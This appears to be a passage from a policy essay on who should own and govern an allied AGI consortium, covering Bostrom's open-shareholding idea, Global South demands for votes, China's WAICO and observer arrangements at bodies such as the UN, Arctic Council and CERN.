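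The comparison is less favourable to Bostrom if the alternative is an allied consortium. Forethought's nine founding countries have about 9.3 per cent of the world's population, so equal stakes for all their citizens would give a Gini coefficient of 0.91, in the middle of his range for open shareholding. Allowing for the larger American share of the founders' votes raises this to about 0.94. By this measure, open investment is only slightly more equal than the consortium, and share classes with extra votes could easily erase the difference. But the Gini coefficient doesn't measure where owners live, and Bostrom is right that shareholders would come from many more than nine countries.

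Bostrom adds that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares on behalf of people too poor to invest, and that taxes on AGI profits would pay for public services. He also suggests the gains might be so large that a tiny amount of generosity would be enough for everyone. Someone with 1,000 galaxies could give away 0.1 per cent of them and provide every living person with about ten solar systems. He doesn't rely on this argument, because the gains might not arrive and people might behave differently if they did. The recipients would also have no say in decisions, even if the gains did arrive.

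A commenter on an online copy of the paper objects that the model would give founders and early investors an enormous windfall for work that the commenter thinks has made the world more dangerous. Bostrom answers that they invested under the existing rules, which creates a presumption against confiscating their gains later, and that governments could still tax very large fortunes more heavily. Such a tax would redistribute some money, but probably to citizens of the countries that collect it.

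### Whether members and shareholders could keep what they had

A country that joined or invested might still lose its stake once AGI worked. Bostrom thinks shares are safer than treaty rights, and cites Britain's experience with the atomic bomb. Britain helped the United States develop the bomb under wartime agreements that promised full cooperation after the war, but in 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act and cut Britain off. If that could happen to one of America's closest allies, it could happen to a late entrant to MAGIC. Even a formal treaty offers limited protection in American courts, because Congress can override it with a later law.

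The US Constitution, by contrast, requires due process and fair compensation when the government takes private property, and foreign owners can sue. Bostrom acknowledges exceptions, such as freezes on foreign assets during security crises, but he doesn't address the loss of voting rights. Compensation protects the value of a share but not the vote attached to it, so the US government could buy out every foreign shareholder at a fair price and leave them with no control over AGI.

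He also proposes more practical defences. The company could keep some data centres and model weights abroad, so that a seizure would not capture everything. Politicians and business leaders who owned shares would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure. Several countries could also hold cryptographic keys to the American data centres, which would run only while enough of those countries sent regular signals. With nine key-holders and a minimum of four signals, shutting the data centres down would take at least six countries withholding their signals.

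This might work if the United States agreed to it and could not disable it. But it would give the key-holding governments a collective veto, and someone would have to choose those governments. Open investment was supposed to make reserved places for outsiders unnecessary, yet a country that held only a key might have more power over AGI Corp than one that held only shares.

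## The case for giving excluded states seats and votes

A country could sign the MAGIC treaty or buy shares in AGI Corp and still have no say over the training limit. Another group of writers, many of them from Africa and Asia, see this lack of a say as the main problem. Few of them write about an allied AGI consortium. They discuss AI governance in general and mostly address the United Nations or the governments that host AI summits, so anyone arguing for seats in a consortium has to adapt these writers' arguments.

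### What the advocates ask for

Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome* that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could affect whether AI causes a global catastrophe. Most research on that danger had looked only at the United States, China and Europe. Abungu et al. want governments to bring Global South countries into international talks early, before those countries have to fight for a place, but leave open who would vote on what.

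*Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024) divides the problem into voice (a say in how AI is governed) and access (the ability to use or build it). Its near-term recommendations are mostly about access: better internet connections, national data infrastructure and AI education. It also recommends increasing voice by strengthening regional bodies, which can speak for dozens of small states.

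In July 2026 two networks of civil society groups from developing countries, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, made five demands of the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. According to the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), they want the Dialogue to end "AI extractivism", make rich countries carry more of the responsibility, hold companies to account, govern data more equitably and invest in public computing power. Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, describes the last of these as a network of research centres that scientists from developing countries could use. None of the five demands is for a board seat. The public computing network could also conflict with a consortium, which would forbid the network to train anything above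 the limit.

In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) argue for a framework centred on the United Nations. They led this work for the World Internet Conference, which is based in China, and many contributors work for Chinese companies or state institutions. They criticise export controls and technology blockades. An allied consortium would use these to enforce its limit, so they are in effect arguing against having such a consortium.

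Proponents of seats and votes admire the World Trade Organization (WTO) for its binding procedure for settling disputes, and a similar procedure would be useful inside a consortium. Under Forethought's draft, the members could strip Kenya of its good standing, and Kenya would have no appeal. An independent tribunal might protect Kenya better than a handful of votes would. But a powerful member could disable the tribunal, as the United States did at the WTO by blocking the appointment of appeal judges until, in December 2019, too few remained to hear cases.

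*The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration*, published by Tech Policy Press, comes closest to proposing a seat for excluded states. It calls for a permanent UN group on catastrophic and frontier risks, with balanced regional membership, in which governments outside the rich world would help write the risk rules. But the group would have no authority over a consortium.

A stronger version of the case would go further than any of these writers do and give every state that has to obey the training limit a vote on the limit and its enforcement, but no access to the consortium's models. This version is worth testing because it would give those states real power while avoiding the most obvious security objection.

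### Seven countries in everything, 118 in nothing

Advocates often point out that seven of the UN's 193 members took part in all seven leading AI governance initiatives, and 118 took part in none. Those 118 were spread very unevenly across regions. The count comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of a UN expert advisory body, published in September 2024.

| UN regional group | Member states | In none of the seven |
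|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |

The initiatives were the OECD and G20 principles on AI (both 2019), the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024), a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI (2022), a statement by G7 ministers (2023), and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits (2023 and 2024).

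Seven countries were in all seven initiatives, but that figure depends on the experts' decision to include a G7 statement, which ruled out every country outside the G7. The seven were the G7 members: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Two more countries were in the other six initiatives, so without the G7 statement, nine countries would have been in every initiative.

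Leaving it out would not change the figure of 118. But the experts also excluded regional agreements, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. Poor countries do vote in UNESCO and the General Assembly.

The count measures participation rather than influence. Kenya and Nigeria both signed the Bletchley Declaration, so they are not among the 118, but signing gave neither of them a vote. According to draft slides presented at UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development conference, only 9 of the top 60 AI nations were among the 118. The other 51 had joined at least one initiative.

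Some later versions of the count drop its qualifications. A UN press release quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* referred to seven "recent prominent" initiatives. A year later, the World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) described the same seven countries as parties to "all the current significant" ones. By then the General Assembly had created new AI bodies. India has since hosted the first AI summit in what Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* calls a Global Majority country (roughly, one in the Global South). The count describes 2024 well but shouldn't be quoted without that date.

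### A ban needs other governments to enforce it

The best practical argument for votes is that a training ban fails if governments outside the consortium don't enforce it. Abungu and colleagues list several ways a Global South country could matter. It might build its own supercomputer or host data centres that foreign developers rent. Its programmers might fine-tune an openly released model, training it further to change what it can do. Or its workers might rate a model's answers to help developers train it.

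In some cases, one careless government could endanger every country. In *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, written before the 2023 Bletchley summit, Adan argues that the whole world would be exposed if a single country failed to stop someone publishing a tool useful for designing biological weapons. Encode Justice (2025), a youth-led campaign group, also warns of regulatory arbitrage, in which companies move to whichever country has the weakest rules.

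Little of this applies to very large training runs if the consortium controls the supply of advanced chips. Abungu and colleagues point out that India had built 18 supercomputers under its national programme by 2023, and that four of them were on the list of the world's 500 fastest. But a chip embargo could prevent India from building the far larger machines that frontier training requires, and Kenya could not afford one even without an embargo.

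Fine-tuning a model is harder to stop than the original training. It usually takes far less computation, so a FLOP limit wouldn't restrict it, and the programmers might not need any embargoed chips. The consortium would need the local government to regulate them. India has plenty of people who could do this work. Software developers there contributed 24.2 per cent of AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, compared with 14 per cent for the United States, according to figures that Abungu and colleagues take from Stanford's 2022 AI Index. But the danger depends on somebody releasing a powerful model's weights. If the consortium never released its own, outsiders could fine-tune only older, stolen or smuggled models.

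The workers who rate answers give their governments less leverage, since a developer could move the work to another country.

The consortium has a strong practical reason to want India's cooperation and a much weaker one to want Kenya's, so the compliance argument alone would justify votes for perhaps a dozen countries. Needing a country's cooperation also doesn't prove that it must have a vote, because the consortium could buy that cooperation with money and trade, as Forethought proposes.

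Advocates reply that exclusion causes resentment that money may not remove. Abungu and colleagues expect countries that had to struggle for a voice to be deeply suspicious of whatever the others agreed. They also expect exclusion to anger many people within rich countries, some of which have large immigrant communities from the Global South. Adan treats early inclusion as a kind of diplomatic capital and cites two agreements that seem to have failed without it, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement.

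These examples support the point about anger at home better than the one about suspicious outsiders. France walked out of the investment talks in 1998 after campaigners and several governments had turned against them, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting agreement in 2012. Poor countries disliked both, but politicians in rich countries defeated them. An AGI consortium might face similar opposition if voters in Canada or Germany came to see it as a cartel.

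### Harms that the founders might not notice

Countries that use AI without producing it may suffer different harms from those its makers expect. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) centres its account of AI's global harms on this distinction between consumers and producers. It also notes that a 2021 Lloyd's Register Foundation poll found the most distrust of AI in lower-income countries. But people may distrust a technology for reasons unrelated to the harm it does them. Adan argues more directly that many Global South countries have already faced AI problems that are rarer in rich ones, and that some have expertise from collecting and labelling the data on which developers train their models.

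This is a good reason to consult them, but a weak reason to give them votes. A Kenyan laboratory that found a model failing dangerously in Swahili could report the fault even if its government had no seat on the board. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide* (Podar, 2025) summarises the Encode Justice recommendations, which include setting up AI safety institutes in the Global South. Such institutes could do much of this work. A vote would matter if the consortium ignored the warning, which is quite possible when the people harmed aren't citizens of member states.

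In addition to her practical arguments, Adan makes a separate argument from fairness that people should have a say in rules that will deeply affect their lives.

### What developing states changed in earlier treaties

Abungu and colleagues also argue that developing states have shaped international rules before and could do so again with AI, though their examples vary a lot in quality.

They claim that the Non-Aligned Movement, made up mostly of developing states, "significantly democratized" the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) through its review conferences. The treaty's text doesn't support this. The parties have never amended it, and it still counts only states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, each of which can veto any amendment. The non-aligned states won a stronger review process and some political commitments on disarmament, mainly at the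 1995 conference. In exchange, the treaty became permanent.

The negotiation of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s is a better example. Eight non-aligned countries, including Brazil, India, Mexico and Nigeria, sat on the negotiating committee. The draft that the United States and the Soviet Union presented in August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Under pressure from states without nuclear weapons, the two powers added Article VI, which obliges every party to negotiate on disarmament in good faith. But Article VI sets no deadline, and the nuclear-weapon states still have their weapons. India had a seat throughout and then refused to sign, so early inclusion doesn't guarantee later commitment.

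The claim about the UN climate convention is better supported. The 1992 text includes the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which every country must help protect the climate but rich countries must do more. Developing states secured this principle in the original convention, and as a result the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets only for industrialised countries.

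Abungu and colleagues credit India in particular with keeping the principle in the 2015 Paris Agreement. Under Article 4, developed countries "should" take the lead with economy-wide cuts, while developing countries are only encouraged to move towards such targets over time. The agreement still weakened the principle by requiring every country to submit a climate plan. "Should" also replaced "shall" at the last minute because the United States would not accept a legal duty.

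Access to medicines is the strongest example for supporters of seats and votes. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) required patents to last at least 20 years, which made HIV drugs hard for poor countries to afford. African states and their allies, led by South Africa, pressed for a change, and in 2001 the WTO's members declared that governments could license other companies to make a patented drug without the owner's consent. In 2003 they let countries without drug factories import such copies, and they later added this to the agreement. But the import procedure is cumbersome, and its one well-known use is a Canadian company's shipments of HIV medicine to Rwanda.

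In these negotiations, developing states could not only speak but also refuse to ratify a treaty, and at the WTO, which decides by consensus, they could block a decision. Non-members of an AGI consortium could do neither, because the limit would apply to them whether or not they signed. The history therefore supports seats with some power to withhold consent much more strongly than it supports seats without votes.

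### Would more voters mean more delay?

Adan responds to the objection about delay by granting that small, similar groups agree faster, that a few countries produce most of the risk for now, and that rules made by a few countries can spread to the rest. She cites two examples of such spread: the EU's data protection law and the global minimum tax, which began in the OECD and the G20 and grew to include more than 130 countries.

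Her main reply is that early agreements can lock in features that make wider agreement much harder later. She doesn't cite the minimum tax, but it would support her point. Kenya and Nigeria were among four countries that declined to join the deal in October 2021. African states then took international tax to the General Assembly, which voted in 2023 to begin work on a UN convention. The small group reached agreement quickly but ended up with a rival process, the kind of competing coalition Adan warns about.

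She still sees a place for closed talks among developed countries or great powers, and these could include the first negotiation of an AGI treaty. If outsiders got votes later, they wouldn't need 184 separate delegations. Regional bodies like those Adan, Trager and colleagues want to strengthen could each cast votes for many countries, though this would put any country that disagreed with its neighbours at some disadvantage.

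### Voting without access to the weights

The fear of leaks is the easiest objection to answer, because a consortium can grant votes and access separately. Forethought would give non-members access to some models but no vote, and a consortium could equally give them a vote without access. The risk of leaks from giving them a vote depends on how much secret information a voter needs, which varies from one decision to another.

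| Decision | What a voter needs to see | What might leak |
|---|---|---|
| Has a country broken the training limit? | Evidence about that country's data centres | Little about the consortium's own models |
| Should the limit change? | How capable models trained near the limit have become | Hints about the consortium's methods |
| Should a model go on sale? | Results of its safety tests | Ways to misuse the model |
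| How should the consortium protect its weights? | Its security arrangements | Information that would help a thief |

The first two decisions bind outsiders most directly, and nobody needs access to the model weights to vote on them. The last two are more the consortium's own business, although a dangerous product could harm people anywhere.

The drawback of this separation is that a government voting without seeing the evidence has to trust a summary, probably written by the people who want its vote. Zhong, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Global AI Governance*, cite an expert from a Global South NGO who warned that participation without practical safeguards becomes "a theatrical exercise in governance". The UN group proposed in Tech Policy Press would have the power to commission independent technical assessments. A consortium could adapt this idea by letting excluded states appoint a few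 vetted scientists to inspect the evidence and report only their conclusions. Some risk of a leak would remain, but from a few people instead of 184 governments.

### Authoritarian votes, and votes for faster AI

The advocates say less about authoritarian governments. The UN's experts argue that dialogue between countries that are not like-minded can lead to cooperation on safety standards, but that supports talking to such governments, not necessarily giving them votes. Separating votes from access to models reduces the risk somewhat, because a dictator who votes on the training limit doesn't gain a model to use against anyone, though he could still vote for a bad limit.

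A democracy might also vote for looser rules. Abungu and colleagues worry that Global South countries will come to see highly capable AI as essential to their development and support looser international rules. One study they mention projected that AI might double the growth rates of countries like the United States and China by 2035, and even a fraction of that would tempt a poor country. They propose informing officials about the risks, for instance at training conferences, which seems modest given how much growth could be at stake. The two civil society networks want a precautionary approach and a moratorium on AI systems that endanger human rights, which is almost the opposite policy. But they don't speak for governments, and nobody knows which view would win a vote.

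One way to limit the damage would be to let outsiders block changes but not pass them on their own. Suppose a new training limit needed two-thirds of the members' votes and a majority of the 184 outsiders. The outsiders could never raise the limit by themselves, but 92 of them, exactly half, could stop the members from lowering it. That matters because a fixed limit allows increasingly dangerous models as algorithms improve. To address this, the members could have the power to lower the limit at once for a year, after which the cut would lapse unless a majority of the outsiders had approved it. The members would have that year to convince those governments that the cut was about safety and wasn't meant to keep competitors out.

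## The case for building institutions outside the consortium

Excluded states would still need the consent of the consortium's members to get a vote on the training limit. Some governments and writers would therefore prefer these states to put their effort into bodies that the United States doesn't lead. A large example since July 2026 has been the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China proposed and hosts in Shanghai.

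Much of the enthusiasm for WAICO is advocacy. *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (2026), an opinion piece from a Chinese state outlet, compares today's export controls to the early nuclear age, when, it says, powerful countries used safety as a pretext for keeping a technology to themselves. Imran Khalid, a columnist in the Mail & Guardian, promises developing countries "partnership, not patronage". There is still a reasonable argument for WAICO, which is that Kenya could join without asking Washington, while outsiders get nothing from the consortium until advocates of seats persuade Washington to agree.

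WAICO also has different priorities from Western-led bodies. *China Plants The Flag*, a newsletter commentary by aicentral, cites a June 2026 study that compared WAICO with fifteen other AI governance bodies and found that none of the eight Western or like-minded ones put development at the centre of its agenda. A government that worries more about hospitals and computing power than about losing control of AGI might well prefer WAICO for that reason alone.

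### Who has joined WAICO and who decides

Representatives of 29 states signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), a statement from China's foreign ministry, the agreement makes WAICO an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes AI cooperation and global AI governance. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July.

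*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that follows technical standards in China, lists all 37. Sixteen are in Asia (counting Russia), thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan and South Africa, but not India, Nigeria or any G7 or EU country.

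Later counts are higher. The Russian business site Klerk.ru gives 38 signatories in *Russia Becomes a Co-founder of the World AI Cooperation Organization*, and Pakistan's foreign minister has spoken of about 50, according to SANA's *Pakistan Joins a China-led World AI Organization*. Neither report names the additional states. Kazakov (2026) reported for the broadcaster Vesti that Russia signed in July but its government accepted the agreement only in November, so some of the other signatories may still need approval at home.

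SESEC relays a Chinese estimate that the 37 states have nearly half of the world's population and territory. The population share looks too high, because national figures add up to about 3.3 billion people, or 40 per cent of the world. More than two-fifths of those people live in China.

A Council makes WAICO's decisions and can admit non-member states as observers, while a Secretariat carries the decisions out. Neither SESEC nor the Chinese foreign ministry reports the Council's voting rule, which an excluded state would want to know. If decisions required consensus, Kenya could block any of them, but so could China. If they required only a simple majority, 19 of the 37 members could outvote China.

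Even under the more generous rule, Kenya would vote only on WAICO's own work. SESEC lists three priorities: helping countries build AI skills and technology, matching suppliers of AI with users, and supporting the UN. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a regional communications body to which six of the founders belong, adds common technical standards, systems that work together, and support for open-source software. None of this involves building AGI jointly, and these accounts mention no Council power over what Chinese companies train. A Council seat might therefore rank high on the ladder of rights, but WAICO controls no frontier model.

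The Chinese opinion piece says WAICO gives developing countries a seat "at the drafting table", but some of them had little time to help draft the founding agreement. On 25 June 2026, three weeks before the signing, Serbia's government approved the basis for negotiating and concluding the agreement, according to Tanjug's *Serbia becomes WAICO founding member* (2026). Serbian officials may have seen drafts earlier, but three weeks is a very short time for 29 governments to negotiate a treaty, and China had probably settled most of the text by then.

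### What China has promised

The most concrete offers at the launch came from China itself. It promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, or 1,000 a year. The Group of 77 has more than 130 members, so an even split would give each of them seven or eight places a year. China will also set up cooperation centres for members of regional groups, including the African Union, the Arab League, BRICS and ASEAN (the Association of Southeast Asian Nations). It plans to help 30 more countries use Mazu, an AI system that warns of extreme weather.

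None of these pledges seems to depend on WAICO membership. India belongs to BRICS and Nigeria to the African Union, so both could use the centres without joining. This makes China's offer look less like a reward for loyalty, but it also gives governments less reason to join.

Openly released models are available even more widely, since anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. The hardware is a serious obstacle for the largest ones. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced during the Shanghai conference, has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at half a byte each. A laboratory in Nairobi would need at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to load the model, and more to serve many users. Smaller open models need far less, but they are usually less capable.

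Some members already want more than this. At a WAICO meeting in Beijing, an Iranian official called for all countries to have affordable access to computing power and AI models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Iran also asked for a department on AI ethics, and one of its officials said some other members liked the idea. The Council's response will be better evidence of the members' influence than anything in the launch speeches. Pakistan's foreign minister expects WAICO's governing board to meet for the first time in mid-December.

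### Equal places at the United Nations

The UN offers excluded states a different route, in which no single country acts as host and main donor. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly, where each member has one vote, adopted resolution 79/325. The resolution set the terms for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

Governments meet in the Dialogue to discuss AI policy, and every UN member can attend on the same terms. The panel's 40 experts, no more than two from any one country, write a yearly assessment of AI's risks and opportunities. They serve as individuals, so neither Kenya nor the United States has a seat on the panel.

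Neither body can stop a training run or make a developer hand over its safety tests. The panel's reports are explicitly meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The reports could still give excluded states an alternative to the consortium's account of how dangerous a model is. But a secretive consortium might tell the panel very little, which would limit what the panel could assess.

The July 2025 draft, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), also limits the Dialogue and the panel to non-military AI, which could matter even more. An AGI project that several governments owned partly for strategic reasons might fall outside that scope, particularly if the United States classified it as military. The UN bodies could not then discuss the project, even though it had banned everyone else from frontier training.

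António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, seems to regard the two routes as compatible. In Shanghai he called WAICO a "natural development" of China's earlier governance initiative and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The UN route comes much closer to that ideal, since every state already has a seat there, but no one decides at the UN what to build.

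### States in both camps

Some governments have joined American initiatives alongside or instead of Chinese ones. The table compares the 37 named WAICO signatories with the ten signatories of Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains and the 17 endorsers of October's Kyoto Vision on AI in science.

| State | WAICO | San Francisco Declaration | Kyoto Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Yes | No | Yes |
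| Kazakhstan | Yes | No | Yes |
| Brazil | Yes | No | No |
| Kenya | Yes | No | No |
| India | No | Yes | No |
| Singapore | No | Yes | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nigeria | No | No | No |

Indonesia and Kazakhstan are the only states on both the WAICO list and the Kyoto list. None of the ten San Francisco signatories is on the WAICO list, but Pax Silica has other members that could be.

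Kazakhstan has been a willing member of WAICO. Its minister for AI signed the agreement, and its president told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI. Less than three months later, Kazakhstan also endorsed an American declaration.

It gave up very little to do so, but may also have gained little. The Kyoto Vision's endorsers promised to widen researchers' access to AI tools, data, computing infrastructure and laboratories, to support young scientists, and to experiment with ways of funding research, such as prizes and rapid grants. But the IANS account gives no amount of computing power and no indication of whether any country would open its machines to another's scientists. India's place in Pax Silica brings it into talks on supply chains and perhaps closer to American technology, but none of these memberships gives a government a vote on how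 anyone builds AGI.

### Bargaining power or a choice of patron

A government usually gets a better deal if it has a tolerable alternative should talks fail. WAICO could give an excluded state that bargaining power over an allied consortium only if it offered some substitute for what the consortium withholds. Under Forethought's plan, the consortium would mainly withhold frontier chips, cheap access to the best models and, from a country that breaks the limit, all AI-related trade.

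China can supply some AI models and chips. Aicentral reports that Kimi K3's benchmark scores approach those of the leading American models, and that Huawei has shown a cluster of 8,192 chips designed to work without American semiconductors. If the consortium offered Malaysia a poor deal, Malaysia might reasonably threaten to buy from China instead. The consortium would have to take that threat seriously, because Malaysia already has a large data-centre industry and could host training runs that the consortium wanted to prevent.

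The threat would depend on Chinese factories and laboratories, however, so Malaysia could make it without belonging to WAICO. It would also work much less well for Kenya, which has fewer data centres and less money to spend.

Belonging to both camps might help more, as long as both allow it. Forethought's conditions for good standing do not mention membership of other organisations. Kenya could stay in WAICO, send people to Chinese training courses and still collect its dividend from the consortium. It would have to choose only if it hosted a training run above the limit, because it would then lose the dividend and the trade. Kenya could therefore keep both memberships indefinitely if it never hosted such a run, even though the threat to host one is what makes its WAICO membership valuable.

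There is some sign that the two powers are competing for members. The Kyoto Vision followed the WAICO signing by less than three months and attracted two of WAICO's founders. It could be an American counter-offer, but IANS links it to a July report on reforming American science, an explanation that is at least as plausible. If it was a counter-offer, it required very little of the United States.

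Excluded states would probably still need a patron, even if they pooled their money. WAICO has announced no joint training project, but suppose its 36 signatories other than China wanted to train a model just below Forethought's limit of 10^27 FLOP, which the consortium would allow. On Belfield's projection, the computing cluster would cost about $10 billion, or roughly $280 million per state. Brazil could afford that and Lesotho could not, but the richer states could cover the difference. However, the consortium would sell frontier chips only to its members, so the group would probably have to buy them from China.

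Dependence could also grow gradually through technical standards. If Kenya built its public services around Chinese specifications, switching to American or Indian systems would become expensive, and its threat to leave Chinese suppliers would be less believable. Standards that work with every supplier's systems would have the opposite effect. SESEC says it is still unclear whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that the organisation doesn't need formal authority to shape how countries use AI.

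On this evidence, WAICO mostly offers excluded states a second patron. This is useful, especially to states that both sides want as partners. Indonesia, for example, can tell each power what the other has offered. Iran, by contrast, has few alternatives to China because of American sanctions, so it is in a weak position to insist on the affordable computing power it asked for in Beijing. WAICO might give its members more bargaining power with China itself if they voted together in the Council, but that depends on the voting rule and on whether governments as different as those of Brazil, Iran and Serbia could agree on what to demand.

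Having two patrons is also an advantage only while they compete, and there are small signs that they might reach an agreement. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. China's ambassador in Washington later invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. If China joined the allied consortium, as Forethought hopes, it would have to accept the training limit, and its companies could no longer offer the rest of the world an independent supply of frontier models. Such a deal might make AGI much safer, but it would also take away most of Malaysia's bargaining power, and Malaysia would probably have no part in the negotiations.

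## Observer status: what it gives and what it withholds

A consortium could let Malaysia into its meetings without giving it a vote. The members would give up very little by doing this, though Forethought doesn't include it among the benefits of good standing. Its value to Malaysia is disputed. A government without a vote may only watch others decide, while its presence makes the decision look more widely supported than it was. But it may also hear about a decision early enough to object, or notice that the members have broken a promise.

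Much depends on what the status includes, because it is a bundle of separate rights:

- Notice: hearing about a meeting early enough to prepare for it.
- Documents: receiving the agenda, the papers under discussion and the minutes.
- Attendance: sitting in on open meetings, and sometimes on closed ones.
- Speaking: usually after the members, and often only if the chair agrees.
- Proposals: putting forward a text, an amendment or an agenda item.
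- Working groups: joining the smaller bodies where specialists do the drafting.

Observers normally cannot vote, block a consensus or stand for office. States on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), by contrast, can vote.

### Palestine at the General Assembly

The UN Charter doesn't mention observers. According to the United Nations' *About Permanent Observers*, the practice began in 1946, when the Secretary-General accepted an observer from Switzerland. Permanent observers have free access to most meetings and relevant documents. Switzerland didn't join the UN until 2002, so a rich country can evidently accept observer status for decades.

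Palestine, a non-member observer state since 2012, now has far more rights than Switzerland had as an observer. The General Assembly first gave it some extra rights so that it could chair the Group of 77 in 2019 (United Nations, *State of Palestine to Gain Enhanced Rights, Privileges in GA Work*, 2018). On 10 May 2024, the Assembly voted 143 to 9, with 25 abstentions, to grant it many more, according to a brief from the American think tank FDD, *UN General Assembly Facilitates Palestinian End Run around Security Council* (2024).

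The Secretary-General's note on that decision, *Implementation of General Assembly resolution ES-10/23* (United Nations, 2024), lists the new rights. Palestine sits among the members in alphabetical order. It may submit proposals and amendments, add items to the agenda of regular sessions, speak for a group of states and ask for a vote on a proposal. One of its delegates could become President of the General Assembly. But Palestine still cannot vote in the Assembly or stand for election to other UN organs.

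Palestine can therefore write a resolution, get it onto the agenda and call for a vote, but it cannot vote. These rights still give it a lot of influence because many members sympathise with it. The same rights would give Kenya less influence in Forethought's consortium, where nine founders hold two-thirds of the votes and Kenya would have to persuade several of them to support its text.

The 2024 decision also shows why members hesitate to give observers more rights. An early draft would have put Palestine "on equal footing with member states". Diplomats told the American broadcaster GPB that Russia and China, which both support Palestinian membership, worried about setting a precedent for Kosovo and Taiwan. The final text calls the arrangement exceptional. A consortium would have a similar worry, because if it gave Kenya certain rights, Iran could ask for the same ones.

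### The conditions at the Arctic Council

Only the eight states with Arctic territory make decisions in the Arctic Council, and they do so by consensus (Arctic Council, 2013). *Six activities of Observers in the Arctic Council* (Chater, 2024) counts 38 observers, 13 of them states, including China, India and Britain. None of those 13 can become a member, because membership is limited to the eight Arctic states.

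Applicants have to meet political conditions. The Council considers how far an applicant recognises the members' sovereignty and jurisdiction in the Arctic, and whether it has the will and the money to support the work of the region's Indigenous peoples. A consortium might similarly require observers to recognise its right to set the training limit. India would then have to accept that right before it could attend a meeting to argue about the limit.

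Under the Arctic Council's manual for observers, observers receive the agenda 30 days ahead and see the same papers as the members, except those marked as restricted. They may speak after the members if the chair allows it. The members' heads of delegation may meet in private at any time. Observers may propose a project through a member, but their combined funding for it may not exceed the members' own unless senior officials agree, presumably so that a rich observer cannot buy control of the work.

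Observer status at the Arctic Council lasts only "for such time as consensus exists among Ministers". On a plain reading, any one of the eight members could end it by withdrawing its agreement. In 2019 Mike Pompeo, then US Secretary of State, reminded China that its observer status depended on respect for the Arctic states' sovereign rights.

Six Indigenous organisations have a better position in the Arctic Council than observers do, as Permanent Participants. They may attend every meeting, add agenda items and propose projects themselves, and the members must consult them fully, but they take no part in the consensus. If a consortium wanted to give Kenya a serious hearing without a vote, this would be a better model than the Council's observer status.

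### What money buys at CERN

CERN's Council holds three kinds of meeting. Under its rules (CERN, 2023), anyone may attend Open meetings, and observer states may attend Restricted meetings for the items the Council agrees on. Closed meetings are for member states, a few officials and anyone the president invites. Member states and the president may propose amendments, but only member states may vote.

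In 2010 the CERN Council decided to phase out observer status for states, as CERN Courier reported at the time. In 2019 it decided instead to keep the status for countries that contribute substantially to a major project. Japan qualified by contributing to the upgrade of CERN's largest accelerator, for which the minimum was 25 million Swiss francs. It had agreed to provide equipment and other goods worth 23 million, so it added 2 million in cash (CERN, 2024).

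Since Open meetings are already public, Japan mainly gained the right to speak at them and to attend Restricted discussions of the upgrade. Its observer status will expire when the project ends, unless Japan pays towards another one. The Council made this decision in a Closed meeting, which observers have no right to attend.

Associate membership offers more than observer status. Associates may send a representative and one adviser to Restricted meetings, though like observers they don't vote in the Council. Their citizens can apply for fixed-term jobs and their companies can bid for contracts, according to Control Design's *Ireland becomes associate member state of CERN*. Emmanuel Tsesmelis, who headed CERN's relations with associate and non-member states, says associates pay at least 10 per cent of a full member's contribution, and never less than 1 million francs a year. The amount Japan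 pledged would cover a small economy's payments at that minimum for 25 years. CERN's *Member States* lists Brazil, India and Pakistan among the eleven associates, so a fee that rises with the size of the economy seems to bring in some of the countries an AGI consortium would leave out.

An observer that pays can still lose its status. The CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status by resolution on 8 March 2022, twelve days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

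### How Taiwan lost its invitation

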